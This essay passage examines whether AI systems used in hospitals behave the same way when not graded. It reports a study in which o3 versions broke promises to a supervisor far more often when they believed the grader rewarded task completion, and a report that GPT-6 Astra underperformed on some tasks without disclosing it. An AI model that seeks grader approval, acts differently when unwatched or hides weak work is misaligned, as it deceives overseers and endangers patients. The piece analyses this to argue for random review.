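All these methods test an AI while it is being graded, so a hospital that relies on the results has to assume that the AI will behave the same way when nobody is grading it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In training, an automated grader scores a model's work. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer wants, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. Models that learned either lesson behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

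To separate them, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its training. The table gives how often each broke the promise:

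| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested it under those conditions would have concluded it was very honest. But its sensitivity to the grader had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

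These versions had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. But the study shows that a model can become better at its work while becoming more dependent on the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training might not remove the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will pass that training too. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on the physics problems, had done poorer work on some other tasks without disclosing it.

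Physicians also behave differently when someone is watching. Researchers have repeatedly found that hospital staff clean their hands more often when they can see an observer. Michael Barnett and colleagues reported in 2017 that Medicare patients admitted to hospitals during unannounced inspections were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the weeks before and after (7.0 versus 7.2 percent). The inspectors could not have learned from their visit what care was like in an ordinary week.

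An inspector's presence usually changes physicians' work only modestly, because most of them want their patients to recover either way. An AI that has learned to seek a grader's approval has no such reason to do well once it believes the grader has gone. It might still do well out of habit, but no one can tell from its test results whether it will.

A hospital can reduce the problem by reviewing ordinary cases picked at random afterwards, so that nothing identifies them as a test. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews 20. If the AI cannot tell which 20 will be reviewed, they are a fair sample of the rest. But the physician will catch only the kinds of mistakes that physicians can recognize. With hand-washing, a hospital can also count infections, which patients catch whether or not anyone was watching the staff. It has no comparable measure for advice that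 no physician can judge and whose results nobody will see for decades.
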